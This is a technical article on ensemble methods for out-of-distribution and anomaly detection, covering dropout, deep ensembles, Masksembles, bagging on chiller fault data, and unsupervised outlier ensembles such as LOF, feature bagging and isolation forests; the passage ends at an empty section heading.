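Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran a larger comparison on data shifted away from the training distribution. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images at five levels each. In online advertising data, they replaced some of the categorical input values with random ones. The table shows the median Brier score over the shifted data, where lower is better. The ensemble had ten networks, and the dropout methods used 128 passes.

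| Data | One network | Dropout before the last layer only | Dropout in many layers | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.425 | 0.416 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
| ImageNet | 0.733 | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.667 |
| Advertising | 0.385 | 0.379 | 0.373 | 0.366 |

The ensemble had the best median on all three. On CIFAR-10, dropout in many layers achieved about 60% of the ensemble's improvement over a single network, but on ImageNet it did worse than a single network. The ranking can also change with the size of the shift. On the advertising data, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60% of the category labels were random.

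Ovadia and colleagues also checked whether the ensemble performed better only because it had more weights. They doubled the number of filters in a single network and in the dropout network, but neither became more accurate or better calibrated under medium to strong shifts.

The Brier score measures calibration as well as classification accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about OOD detection. In a separate test on DNA sequences, the researchers trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria and added 60 unknown classes at test time. Deep ensembles again did best, followed by dropout. Even so, fewer than 65% of the predictions that the ensembles made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

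### What do recent tests show?

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*. They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 and used photos of house numbers as OOD inputs. Dropout had an AUROC of 0.884, compared with 0.893 for a single network and 0.924 for a deep ensemble. The difference between dropout and the single network is well within the variation over five repetitions, so dropout gave no clear benefit.

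This happened even though the dropout members disagreed more on the OOD inputs. The divergence between their outputs rose from 0.022 on ordinary test images to 0.122 on house numbers, compared with a rise from 0.037 to 0.277 in the deep ensemble. Higher average disagreement on OOD inputs does not guarantee better detection, because AUROC depends on how much the scores of individual ordinary and OOD images overlap, and a single network already produces a fairly informative score.

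BatchEnsemble did no better than dropout in this test, with an AUROC of 0.888, and its members were almost identical. Wen and colleagues got different results, which Zamyatin and colleagues attribute largely to Wen and colleagues' bigger networks and longer training. BatchEnsemble and dropout both rely on shared weights, but how diverse the members remain evidently depends on the set-up.

Evidence on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, is limited. Wen and colleagues tested dropout on translation and found that text predictions from 16 dropout passes were no better than those from one ordinary pass. Their test did not measure OOD detection.

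Researchers still use dropout as a standard baseline. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) includes it in a comparison on brain signals, partly because it leaves the model and its training unchanged. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) applies dropout at a rate of 0.5 just before the last layer of a ResNet-18 and scores inputs by the mutual information over 20 passes. Every pass receives the same 512 features from the rest of the network, and only the final step varies. Ovadia and colleagues found that dropout in this position gave lower uncertainty on shifted and OOD data than dropout in many layers. A poor result for last-layer dropout therefore doesn't show how well dropout works elsewhere in a network.

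Direct comparisons of dropout with sample bagging are rarer. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) describes one from 2021 in which Nguyen and colleagues predicted radiation doses for cancer treatment. Bagging had lower error than dropout, and the two gave comparable uncertainty estimates.

### Can fixed masks make the members more different?

Durasov and colleagues designed Masksembles as a compromise between dropout and separate networks. It uses a small number of masks that stay the same throughout training and testing:

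1. Choose the number of masks N, the number of units M that each mask keeps, and a scale S of at least 1.
2. Create a layer with M × S units. For each mask, choose M of them at random to keep, then delete any unit that no mask uses.
3. During training, pick one of the N masks at random for each example.
4. For a new input, run the network once with each mask and compare the outputs.

Each mask keeps a share 1/S of the units, so two masks both keep a given unit with probability 1/S², and at least one keeps it with probability 2/S − 1/S². Dividing the two gives

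overlap ≈ 1/(2S − 1)

The overlap is complete at S = 1, a third at S = 2 and a fifth at S = 3. The overlap at S = 2 matches that of dropout with a rate of 0.5, since both keep half of the units. Unlike in dropout, however, some units belong to only one member. With four masks and S = 3, a unit that one mask keeps has a (2/3)³ ≈ 30% chance of being absent from the other three. Training can adapt such units to that member, which is impossible when the masks change constantly. The method approaches ordinary dropout as N grows and a set of separate networks as S grows.

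The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and again used house numbers as OOD inputs. They tuned the dropout rate to about 0.1 and used four members for each ensemble method.

| | One network | Dropout | Masksembles | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| Training time | 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 16 minutes | 40 minutes |
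| Relative size | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 4 |

Masksembles matched the deep ensemble in less than half the training time, but its network was more than twice as large as the dropout network, so the extra units may account for part of its advantage over dropout. On ImageNet, where the researchers kept the network at its original size, Masksembles classified between 70% and 72% of the images correctly, depending on the overlap, compared with 69% for dropout and 74% for four separate networks. Less overlap lowered the accuracy because each member had fewer units.

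### What does each method cost?

Dropout's main savings are in training and storage. Its passes cost about as much as running the same number of separate networks.

| Method | Training runs | Work for each new input | Networks to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout in many layers | 1 | T full passes | 1 |
| Dropout before the last layer | 1 | 1 full pass and T − 1 repeats of the last layer | 1 |
| Masksembles with N masks | 1 | N full passes | 1, often enlarged |
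| Deep ensemble of M networks | M | M full passes | M |

In the image tests by Ovadia and colleagues, dropout used 128 passes for each input and the ensemble used 10, so dropout took almost 13 times as much computation to run, although it took less to train. Fewer passes may be enough. Wen and colleagues found no significant difference between 8 and 128 passes on distorted CIFAR-10 images, and Ovadia and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond five members for both dropout and deep ensembles. Those tests evaluated the averaged prediction, though, and a detector that uses the variance may need more passes to estimate it reliably.

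Training one network with dropout can also take longer than ordinary training. On ImageNet, Durasov and colleagues needed 50 hours to train one ordinary network, 80 for the dropout network and 200 for four separate networks. Dropout saves the most training time when an engineer already has a network trained with it, since measuring disagreement among its predictions then requires no further training.

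## What did a direct comparison on machine faults and wine data find?

Bagged ensembles did slightly better than dropout at detecting cases of intermediate severity, but dropout needed less computation. The method of setting the threshold had a larger effect, changing the detection rate for large forests by about 15 percentage points on one data set and 35 on the other. The comparison does not show whether sample bagging or feature bagging works better, because the researchers varied both at once.

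### What did the researchers compare?

Jin, Tan and colleagues made the comparison in *Are Ensemble Classifiers Powerful Enough for the Detection and Diagnosis* (2020), which is also the source of the cooling-machine example. The machine is a large water-cooled chiller. Its readings come from a research project of the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers (ASHRAE) that recorded the chiller without faults and with several kinds of fault. The comparison used six of these faults, each at four levels of severity.

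The project's engineers produced the faults by reducing one of two water flows, removing or adding refrigerant, mixing nitrogen into it, or plugging condenser tubes to imitate fouling, according to Jin and colleagues' follow-up paper on incipient (mild) anomalies. The 16 features include both water flows, several temperatures and pressures, and the compressor's power use. A reduced water flow therefore changes a feature directly, but a refrigerant leak shows only through its effects on other readings because no feature measures the amount of refrigerant.

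The second data set contains 11 measurements of each white wine, along with a quality grade. The task has the same structure as the one with machine faults, with the highest and lowest grades known and the middle grades unseen.

| | Chiller data | Wine data |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 16 | 11 |
| Training data | Healthy readings and level-four faults | The two extremes of quality |
| OOD test cases | Faults at levels one to three | Wines of middling quality |
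| False positive rate used to pick the best models | 1% | 10% |

The researchers trained bagged decision trees and bagged neural networks with 1 to 64 members. Each member received a random share of the examples and a random share of the features, and kept the same features throughout training. The paper's text and its table differ on whether the smallest share of examples was 10% or 20%. For Monte Carlo dropout, the researchers tried rates from 5% to 25%. They then compared the best 100 models, picked at the false positive rates in the table.

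### How did bagged and dropout members differ?

The dropout members were nearly identical, so adding more of them helped little. This fits the explanation that all passes share one set of weights. The masks also overlap especially heavily at low dropout rates. By the earlier formula, at a dropout rate of 5%, two random masks share about 90% of the units that either one keeps, compared with 60% at a rate of 25%.

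Dropout did slightly worse than the bagged ensembles, but it requires only one trained network. Training a bagged ensemble can take less computation than the number of members suggests. If each of 64 members trains on 10% of the examples, together they process 6.4 times the full data set in each round of training, but the engineer still has to store and run all 64.

The bagged members varied widely in quality, and the weak ones lowered the average. For example, if seven of ten members give a mild fault a probability of 0.7 and the other three give it 0.1, the mean is 0.52, just above the usual cut-off of 0.5. If five members give it 0.1, the mean falls to 0.40 and the ensemble misses the fault, even though the other five detect it.

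Feature bagging could produce such weak members even with plenty of training data. A member trained without one of the water flows may still detect a reduced flow from the water temperatures, but probably less reliably when the reduction is small.

### Why did larger ensembles miss more of the mildest faults?

An ordinary classifier chooses the class with the highest average probability. When Jin and colleagues used this rule, larger ensembles detected fewer of the mildest faults. The decline disappeared when they instead set the threshold from the scores of normal readings, so the rule was the cause.

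To see how this can happen, suppose each tree outputs either "normal" or "fault", independently of the others. A tree outputs "fault" with probability 0.3 for any of the mildest faults and 0.01 for a healthy reading.

1. A single tree detects 30% of these faults and raises false alarms on 1% of healthy readings.
2. In an ensemble of 25 trees, a mild fault receives 7.5 "fault" votes on average, while a healthy reading receives 0.25. The two groups have become much easier to tell apart.
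3. The ordinary rule requires a majority of 13 votes. Only 2% of the mild faults receive that many, because averaging has removed the lucky votes that let a single tree detect some of them.
4. An engineer who allows a false positive rate of 1% can lower the threshold to three votes. Only 0.2% of healthy readings receive that many, but 99% of the mild faults do.

| Trees | Votes needed under the ordinary rule | Mild faults detected | Votes needed for a false positive rate of at most 1% | Mild faults detected |
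|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 16% | 2 | 47% |
| 25 | 13 | 2% | 3 | 99% |

Real trees share errors, so both the decline and the improvement would be less steep. The example also assumes that a tree is more likely to call a mild fault normal than faulty. If each tree had a 0.7 chance of calling a moderate fault faulty, the average would settle above 0.5 and larger ensembles would do better under either rule.

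For large forests, the two rules differed by about 15 percentage points on the chiller data and 35 on the wine data. The larger gap on wine may be partly due to its looser limit on false alarms. Researchers who test only the ordinary rule could conclude that adding members is harmful, even though the extra members made the scores more informative.

The ordinary rule can be even less sensitive when each fault has its own class. If a classifier gives "normal" a probability of 0.4 and divides the remaining 0.6 equally among six faults, each fault gets only 0.1. The most likely class is then "normal", even though the faults have a combined probability of 0.6.

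The threshold also affects how much harm a weak member does. Suppose one member outputs 0.1 for every reading. This can pull the average score for mild faults below a fixed cut-off of 0.5. But it doesn't change the ranking of the readings, so a threshold based on healthy scores moves down too, and the ensemble detects the same faults. A member that gives high scores to random healthy readings does more damage, because the engineer then has to raise the threshold.

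### Does the limit on false alarms hold for new readings?

Jin and colleagues set their thresholds on the training data, which can make a detector's false alarm rate look lower than it would be on new data. A deep tree usually classifies its own training examples correctly, including healthy readings it would have misclassified if it hadn't trained on them.

Suppose each of 64 trees trains on a bootstrap sample, makes no mistakes on the readings in that sample, and wrongly calls 5% of the healthy readings it has not seen faults. About 37% of the trees have not seen a given healthy training reading, so on average only 1.8% of the trees call it a fault. If the trees' errors are independent, a threshold of five fault votes flags fewer than 1% of the healthy training readings but about 22% of new healthy readings.

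An engineer can avoid this by setting the threshold on separate healthy readings. With bagging, the engineer can also reuse the training data by scoring each reading only with the members that did not train on it. This is not possible with dropout, because every pass uses weights learned from all the training data.

Results from an earlier paper by the same group suggest that the problem can be small for neural networks. Jin, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Monte Carlo Dropout Classification Models with Unsupervised Learning Tasks*, tested a dropout classifier on thyroid patients and handwritten digits. They allowed a false positive rate of 10% for the patients and 5% for the digits, and the rates on test data were 11.8% and 5.4%. Trees that memorise their training data could exceed the limit by more, in which case equal rates on the training data would not guarantee a fair comparison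 between trees and networks.

### What does the comparison leave open?

The paper does not report the effects of the sample and feature fractions separately. If an ensemble does well with half of the examples and 14 of the 16 features, the reason might be either restriction or both together. Separating the effects would require some runs that restrict only the examples each member sees and others that restrict only the features. The results also do not cover forests that draw new candidate features at every split.

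Dropout might have done better at higher rates, such as the 50% engineers sometimes use, although a higher rate can also make each pass less accurate. Picking the best models may also have slightly favoured bagging, because the researchers could tune two fractions for bagging but only one rate for dropout.

All the OOD faults and wines lay between classes the models had learned. That makes them a poor guide to new kinds of fault, as the 2019 experiments show. Jin and colleagues trained a dropout classifier on healthy readings and level-four faults from the same chiller. They tested it on milder versions of those faults and on a new fault, too much oil in the machine. Their score was the mean fault output plus the variance across passes.

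They also tested a network that had to both classify readings, as before, and rebuild the healthy ones from its internal features. The table shows the share of readings each network flagged.

| Readings | Dropout classifier | Dropout classifier with the extra task |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy (false alarms) | 6% | 6% |
| Level-one faults | 50% | 62% |
| Level-two faults | 70% | 72% |
| Level-three faults | 90% | 92% |
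| Level-four faults (in the training data) | 100% | 100% |
| Excess oil (a new fault) | 13% | 99.9% |

The plain classifier flagged the new fault only about twice as often as it flagged healthy readings, even though it detected half of the mildest known faults. The researchers argue that a classifier keeps the information that separates known classes and discards much of the rest. Having to rebuild healthy readings makes the network keep more information, which can make a new fault stand out. The improvement came from changing what every ensemble member learned, not from making the members differ more.

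New kinds of input are sometimes easier to detect than intermediate ones. In the digit experiment, the networks trained on zeros as normal data and four other digits as faults. The plain dropout classifier flagged 99.8% of images of digits absent from training, but only 49% of images that blended a zero with one of the known faults. A digit such as 7 looks unlike a zero, whereas the excess-oil readings apparently resembled healthy ones in the features the chiller network had learned.

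### What did the follow-up on mild anomalies find?

The follow-up by Jin and colleagues used the chiller data again and added photographs of the retina from a collection of 88,702 images. Doctors grade diabetic damage to the retina on a similar scale, from none to the most severe. The follow-up treated levels three and four as severe anomalies and milder cases as OOD. The earlier comparison had trained only on level four, so including level three narrowed the gap between the training classes. In the retinal data, level one counted as normal because patients at that level do not need a referral.

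For the chillers, the researchers trained trees and neural networks on random samples of the examples and gave every model all 16 features. The results therefore cover only sample bagging, which the paper does not compare with feature bagging or dropout. Ensembles of 25 models missed fewer mild faults than single models, and both detected almost all the severe ones.

Most of the benefit appeared with only five members. Trees kept improving noticeably up to 25 members, while networks gained less. The researchers suggest this is because individual trees were weaker than individual networks. The difference also fits the earlier finding that trees gain more from bagging because they are unstable.

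The members of the retinal ensembles differed in many ways at once: network design, image resolution, choice of training data, length of training and the strength of random changes to the images, such as changes in brightness. All the networks started from weights already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so random starting weights can have added little variation. The ensembles again missed fewer mild cases, but the experiment cannot show which of these differences helped.

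Adding even a small share of the mild cases to the training data greatly improved detection. Those cases are then no longer OOD, so the improvement is not evidence about diversity. It does suggest that an engineer who can collect a few mild faults should do so before adding more ensemble members.

Jin and colleagues also counted how many of the remaining missed anomalies human reviewers could recover by checking the most uncertain "normal" cases, assuming that they judged every case correctly. Choosing cases by how close the mean score was to the threshold recovered more anomalies than choosing them by variance, in line with a theorem in the paper. Adding the cases chosen by variance recovered few more. Real reviewers would make mistakes, particularly on mild cases, so these counts are too high.

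Ensembles helped little when the detector was trained on healthy readings alone. The researchers bagged one-class support vector machines, which draw a boundary around the normal data and flag whatever falls outside it. Ensembles of 5 and 25 were not much better than a single support vector machine, and they did worse than the tree and network ensembles on both mild and severe faults. The experiment used only the chiller data and sample bagging. One possible reason for the result is that the boundary changes little from one random sample to another, so the members are nearly identical.

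### Can an engineer screen out weak members in advance?

Weak members lower the average, so one remedy is to discard them. For the retinal images, Jin and colleagues removed the networks that performed badly and drew ensembles at random from the rest. Most of the networks they trained had an AUROC above 0.98 on both the training and validation data.

A high AUROC on validation data with only normal and severe cases does not show that a network can detect mild cases, because any boundary in the gap between the two groups gets the same score.

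Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation*, propose validating on a kind of fault that is missing from the training data. With the six chiller faults, the procedure works as follows:

1. Set one fault type aside for the final test.
2. Hold out one of the other five types. Train on healthy readings and the remaining four types, then measure how well the model detects the held-out type.
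3. Repeat until each of the five types has been held out once.
4. Rank the training settings, such as the maximum depth of a tree, by their results. The researchers kept the five best settings.

The new procedure favours settings that detect faults the model has not seen. Ordinary stratified cross-validation, despite its similar name, divides the data so that every part contains all the fault types in the same proportions, and so can favour settings that learn the known faults very precisely. Because the new procedure selects settings rather than individual members, a member that is weak because of an unlucky sample can still enter the ensemble.

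The researchers tested bagged trees and networks on chillers, air-handling units and a simulated power grid. They repeated the experiment for each of 44 groups of faults, treating that group as unseen. Most groups were fault types, but some were fault locations or electrical impedance values. In the cases they plotted, the new procedure missed substantially fewer unseen faults than ordinary cross-validation or a single validation set.

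Those plots cover only eight of the 44 groups, including refrigerant leaks and fouling on the chiller. In the other groups, detectors caught nearly all the faults whichever validation method the researchers used, perhaps because those faults resembled ones in the training data. The procedure therefore seems useful for hard cases, but its average benefit over all 44 groups would be much smaller.

Tan and colleagues also compared two ways of building the final detector. They either retrained a model on all the known faults with the chosen settings, or kept the models from the validation rounds and averaged their outputs. Averaging missed fewer unseen faults than retraining in the eight hard cases and did about equally well on known ones.

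Each model in the averaged detector was trained with a different fault type left out. This resembles sample bagging, except that each model misses a whole group of related examples instead of a random selection. These gaps may make the models differ more on unseen faults. But the averaged detector also contained several times as many models as the retrained one, which could explain part of its advantage.

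For these unseen faults, variance recovered more of the misses than the mean did, the opposite of the follow-up's result for mild anomalies. The researchers left the reason for future work.

The same validation method could help detect mild faults if an engineer has readings at more than one severity level. Training on level four and validating on level three would show which settings place the boundary closer to the healthy readings. Tan and colleagues did not test this, and a setting that detects level three well might still miss level one.

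### What has later work added?

In a later study of heavily distorted CIFAR-10 images, Zamyatin and colleagues again found that dropout members were more alike than the separately trained networks of a deep ensemble, with a divergence of 0.088 compared with 0.176. The two methods were almost equally accurate, at 57.8% and 57.5%, but the deep ensemble gave the correct classes better probabilities. Neither method used bagging, so the result supports only the 2020 comparison's finding about dropout.

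Han and Li (2022), in *Out-of-distribution detection-assisted trustworthy machinery fault diagnosis*, also applied deep ensembles to machine faults that were absent from the training data. For chillers, Mukhopadhyay's doctoral thesis (2024) instead used a method based on a matrix of deviations, which helped models recognise faults at severity levels not included in the training data. Models trained on the ASHRAE data could also diagnose two faults in a smaller chiller. Changing how models represent the readings may therefore help with mild faults even without a more diverse ensemble.

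Anyone can buy the chiller data used in the 2020 comparison from ASHRAE, but results from other studies of the same machine are hard to compare with its results. *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support* (2026) collects detection and false positive rates from several of these studies. One classifier, trained on a small sample, has a false positive rate of about 10%, ten times the limit that Jin and colleagues used to pick their chiller models. Another of the studies reports only accuracy, which does not show how many healthy readings the detector flagged.

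## For detectors trained without anomaly labels, is it better to sample points or features?

Experiments show that the better choice depends on the data. Small samples of points help when anomalies lie close together and hide one another. Small subsets of features can help when many features are irrelevant, but they do harm when most features matter. In the main direct comparison, an earlier one from 2013, sampling points worked better than sampling features and took far less computation, but the set-up favoured sampling points.

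In most of these studies, the detector has to rank every point in unlabelled data that includes some anomalies.

### How does the local outlier factor score a point?

Most of the studies use the local outlier factor (LOF), which estimates the density around each point from the distances to its k nearest neighbours. A point's score is its neighbours' average density divided by its own, so an ordinary point scores about 1 and an outlier scores more. Suppose the cooling machine's readings lie about 0.1 apart under a steady load and about 1 apart under a varying load. A reading 0.8 away from the nearest steady-load readings scores roughly 0.8/0.1 = 8, even though a gap of 0.8 is normal under a varying load.

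The result depends on k, the number of nearest neighbours used, and without labels an engineer cannot tell which k is best. Aggarwal's *Ensemble-Centric Evaluation of Outlier Detection Algorithms* gives an example from medical data on lymph nodes (Lymphography). At its best k, LOF did better than a simpler score, the average distance to the k nearest neighbours, but the simpler score was more stable as k changed.

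### How does feature bagging work without labels?

Lazarevic and Kumar (2005), in *Feature bagging for outlier detection*, applied LOF to random subsets of the features. Aggarwal's textbook chapter *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection* gives the steps for data with d features:

1. Draw a whole number r at random between d/2 and d − 1.
2. Draw r different features at random.
3. Compute the LOF score of every point from those features alone.
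4. Repeat with new draws, then combine the members' results.

With the cooling machine's 16 sensors, r would range from 8 to 15 and average 11.5. Most members would therefore get more features than Ho's trees, which usually got half of them.

Lazarevic and Kumar combined the results in two ways. The breadth-first method lists the top-ranked point of every member, then every member's second-ranked point, and so on, skipping repeats. The cumulative-sum method adds up each point's scores, which gives the same ranking as the mean. With ten members, a point that only one member ranks first is certain to be in the first ten places of the breadth-first list, but the other nine places may all go to normal points. In the cumulative sum, nine ordinary scores can outweigh that point's one high score.

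Lazarevic and Kumar reported improvements over plain LOF on several synthetic and real data sets. According to the textbook chapter, their experiments showed that their method reduces the harm from irrelevant features. Different points stand out in different feature subsets, and the combined score can detect any that stand out often enough.

Feature bagging did not help everywhere. On satellite images, where Lazarevic and Kumar treated the smallest class as the outliers, their results were close to chance. *Subsampling for Efficient and Effective Unsupervised Outlier Detection Ensembles* (Zimek, Gaudet and colleagues, 2013) attributes this to the choice of outliers, since that class closely resembles several others and its members are rare but not unusual. In a worked example in *Anomaly Detection Ensembles* (2022), feature bagging raised the AUROC only from 0.9097 to 0.9101.

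### Why might a smaller sample detect more anomalies?

Zimek and colleagues sampled points instead. Each member estimates densities from a random subset of the data but scores every point in the full data set. If members scored only the points in their own samples, some points might never receive a score.

They argue that a smaller sample can improve even a single detector. Take n points spread evenly through a sphere of radius R in d dimensions. The expected distance from a point to its kth nearest neighbour is then

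expected distance = R(k/n)^(1/d)

Keeping a random fraction m of the points reduces n to nm, which multiplies the distance by (1/m)^(1/d). The table applies this to an example from the paper, with k = 5, two dimensions and a radius of 1. The dense region has 1,000 points and the sparse region has 100.

| Share of points kept | Distance in dense region | Distance in sparse region | Difference | Ratio |
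|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 3.2 |

The ratio stays the same, so the sample preserves the relative densities, but the difference more than triples. Zimek and colleagues argue that the larger difference makes outliers easier to separate from normal points.

This argument is incomplete. Multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves the ranking of the points unchanged, and the random variation in the distances grows by that factor too. In LOF the factor cancels, because the score is a ratio of densities.

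Rearranging the formula suggests a better explanation. The distance in the sample is R[(k/m)/n]^(1/d), which is what the full data would give with k/m neighbours instead of k. The fifth neighbour in a 10% sample is therefore about as far away as the 50th neighbour in the full data. If k = 5 is too small for the data, the sample will do better, but keeping all the points and setting k to 50 could give the same benefit.

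In *Theoretical Foundations and Algorithms for Outlier Ensembles*, Aggarwal and Sathe (2015) set out to correct misconceptions about why outlier ensembles work. They divide a detector's error into squared bias and variance, as Wood and colleagues do for labelled data, although here nobody observes the correct scores. In a later chapter, *Variance Reduction in Outlier Ensembles* (2017), they say that when k shrinks in proportion to the sample, bias rises only slightly and each member has a larger variance than a detector that uses all the data. If k stays fixed, the effect on bias is hard to predict.

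Sampling points can add a lot of variance. In an evenly filled region, the volume of the ball that extends to a point's kth neighbour has a standard deviation across data sets of about 1/√k of its mean, which is 45% for k = 5 and 14% for k = 50. The fifth neighbour in a 10% sample and the 50th in the full data are equally far away on average, but the estimate from the sample is about three times as noisy. Averaging many samples removes part of this noise, but not the part that comes from having only one data set to sample from.

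In *Defying the gravity of learning curve* (2016), Ting, Washio and colleagues objected that the 2015 analysis extended results from density estimation too far. Aggarwal and Sathe reply that it did not use density estimation, but they concede that shrinking k in proportion is a rule of thumb. They say the right adjustment is especially hard to work out for LOF.

### What did the direct comparison find?

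Zimek and colleagues compared subsampling with feature bagging on 60 synthetic and seven real data sets. Each ensemble had 25 members and averaged their scores. The base detector was LOF or one of two related methods, LDOF and LoOP.

On the synthetic data, smaller samples improved more on the base detector. On the real data, subsampling beat the base detector in every case discussed in detail, whereas feature bagging sometimes fell to chance level or below. A 10% sample usually worked best, although it was too small for LDOF on the Lymphography data, which has few cases. On one synthetic data set, the AUROC rose steeply as the ensemble grew from two to ten members and slowly after that.

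Subsampling was also much faster. LOF compares every point with every other point, so its running time grows with the square of the number of points. An ensemble member with a 10% sample compares each point with only a tenth of the data, so 25 such members take about 2.5 times as long as one ordinary LOF run, while 25 feature-bagging members take up to 25 times as long.

The accuracy results are harder to interpret because both methods used the same k. On the synthetic data, the researchers plotted results for k = 3. The third neighbour in a 10% sample is about as far away as the 30th in the full data, whereas feature bagging kept all the points and so reached only the third. They got similar results for k between 2 and 10, but even at k = 10 feature bagging reached only the tenth neighbour. On one real data set, they varied k up to 50. Subsampling and the base detectors improved slightly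 as k grew, while feature bagging was much less stable.

The synthetic outliers also suited subsampling. Each data set had 20 to 40 features, and a point counted as an outlier if it was unusually far from its cluster's centre, measured across all the features. Any subset of the features therefore left out part of the evidence, and feature bagging had no irrelevant features to remove.

Zimek and colleagues expect feature bagging to be useful for data with very many features and subsampling for data with very many points, and they suggest that future work combine the two methods.

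### What do variable subsampling and rotated bagging add?

Aggarwal and Sathe's variable subsampling uses the link between sample size and k. Each ensemble member draws a sample of a different random size while k stays fixed. In the related detectors that Aggarwal describes, sizes range from 50 to 1,000 points. If the full data has 10,000 points and k = 5, the fifth neighbour in a sample of 1,000 is about as far away as the 50th neighbour in the full data. In a sample of 50, it is about as far away as the 1,000th. The ensemble averages over many neighbourhood sizes, so the engineer does not have to find the best one.

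Aggarwal tested several kinds of detector with variable subsampling. On Lymphography and two other data sets, the individual members' AUROCs varied widely, but the ensembles performed about equally well. Averaging protects against a poor choice of detector or k, though an ensemble of different detectors will not consistently beat the best detector in it.

In rotated bagging, each member uses a few randomly oriented directions, each a weighted sum of all the features, instead of a subset of the original features. If a fault shows only in the difference between the chiller's two water temperatures, a member in ordinary feature bagging needs both temperatures to detect it, whereas nearly every member in rotated bagging receives part of the difference, mixed with noise from the other sensors.

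### How does an isolation forest sample both?

An isolation forest is an ensemble of trees that separate points from one another by random cuts. It needs no labels and computes no distances:

1. Draw a small random sample of the points, commonly 256.
2. Choose a feature at random, then a cut at random between the lowest and highest values of that feature in the sample.
3. Divide the sample at the cut, and repeat step 2 in each part until every point is alone or the tree reaches a height limit.
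4. Build more trees in the same way. For each point, average the number of cuts on its path through each tree.

An outlier usually takes few cuts to isolate, because wide gaps surround it and a random cut is likely to fall in one. The textbook chapter gives the example of a 20-year-old with Alzheimer's disease. Many people are 20 and many have Alzheimer's, but one cut on age and one on diagnosis can isolate the rare person who is 20 and has it.

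The score converts the average number of cuts, h, to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 2^(−h/c)

Here c is the average number of cuts expected for the sample size, about 10.2 for 256 points. A point that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes 4 cuts scores 0.76.

The forest samples points once per tree and features once per cut. Its feature sampling is more like that of Breiman's random forests than that of Lazarevic and Kumar's method.

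In Aggarwal's tests, isolation forests gave the best overall results but did badly on a few data sets. He built an extreme case with normal points on the surface of a ball and a single outlier at its centre. The outlier's value is ordinary in every feature, so cuts on single features do not isolate it early. The forest did worse as the number of dimensions grew.

### How do clustered anomalies hide one another?

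Anomalies that lie close together can look like a normal, dense region, an effect called masking. For LOF, this happens when a group of anomalies is larger than k, because each anomaly's nearest neighbours are then other anomalies. Sampling 10% of the points reduces a group of 40 anomalies to about four. With k = 5, each remaining anomaly's neighbourhood then has to include normal points, which makes the anomaly easier to detect.

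Isolation forests can suffer from masking too. Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, use a formula that shows the effect exactly for a single feature. If a forest has infinitely many trees, no height limit and no subsampling, the average number of cuts for a point is

h = Σ (width of gap) / (distance from the point to the far end of the gap)

The sum runs over all the gaps between adjacent points. Suppose there are ten healthy readings at 0, 0.1, ..., 0.9 and one fault at 3.02. The wide gap next to the fault contributes 1 and the nine small gaps contribute 0.35 in total, so the fault takes 1.35 cuts on average, compared with 3.5 for the healthy reading at 0.

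Adding four more faults at 3.00, 3.01, 3.03 and 3.04 raises the average number of cuts needed to isolate the fault at 3.02 to 4.3, because about 3 cuts now fall in the tiny gaps around it. The healthy reading at 0 still takes 3.5 cuts, so it now looks more anomalous than the fault. If a tree's sample contains only the readings at 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 3.02, the fault takes 1.3 cuts and every healthy reading takes at least 2.6.

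Small samples also break up such groups in larger data sets. If 40 of 10,000 readings are nearly identical faults, a sample of 256 contains one fault on average, and about 73% of samples contain at most one.

The best sample size depends on the size of the group of anomalies, which the engineer does not know. Aggarwal and Sathe make this point about early isolation-forest results in which smaller samples did better. Those results came from one data generator, and Aggarwal and Sathe argue that nobody can predict in general the sample size at which masking begins.

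### Can autoencoders differ in their connections instead?

Removing connections at random is another way, besides sampling, to vary detectors trained without labels. Chen, Sathe and colleagues (2017) did this to each autoencoder in an ensemble in *Outlier Detection with Autoencoder Ensembles*. Unlike Monte Carlo dropout passes, these autoencoders do not share weights.

Removing connections hides less information from each member than removing features. Suppose an autoencoder passes 16 sensor readings to eight hidden units, and each member loses each of these connections with probability one half. A given sensor loses all eight of its connections in only 0.4% of members. Two given sensors still share at least one hidden unit in 90% of members, whereas only 23% of members would receive both sensors if each member had a random half of the features. However, members that respond to the same information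 may also share more mistakes. Autoencoders already differ in their random starting weights, so a fair test of removing connections has to include a comparison with an ensemble of complete autoencoders that start from different weights.

### Why do the scores need a common scale?

Ensemble members that use the same method on different samples can produce scores of very different sizes. On average, a squared distance over 15 features is nearly twice as large as one over 8 features of the same kind. In two dimensions, the distance to the kth neighbour is about 4.5 times as large in a sample of 50 points as in one of 1,000. If the ensemble's score is the highest of these distances, without rescaling, it will usually come from the member with the smallest sample.

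A common remedy is to convert each member's scores to Z-values by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This matters less for LOF scores because they are ratios. The documentation of ELKI, a data-mining toolkit, restricts feature bagging to members that run the same algorithm, since different algorithms have incompatible score ranges.

Rescaling all members' scores to the same standard deviation gives a member whose scores are pure noise as much influence as an informative one. Rescaling also doesn't stop LOF from giving extreme or even infinite scores when k points coincide or lie very close together by chance. Bootstrap samples make this more likely because they contain exact copies of some points.

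### When is the maximum better than the mean?

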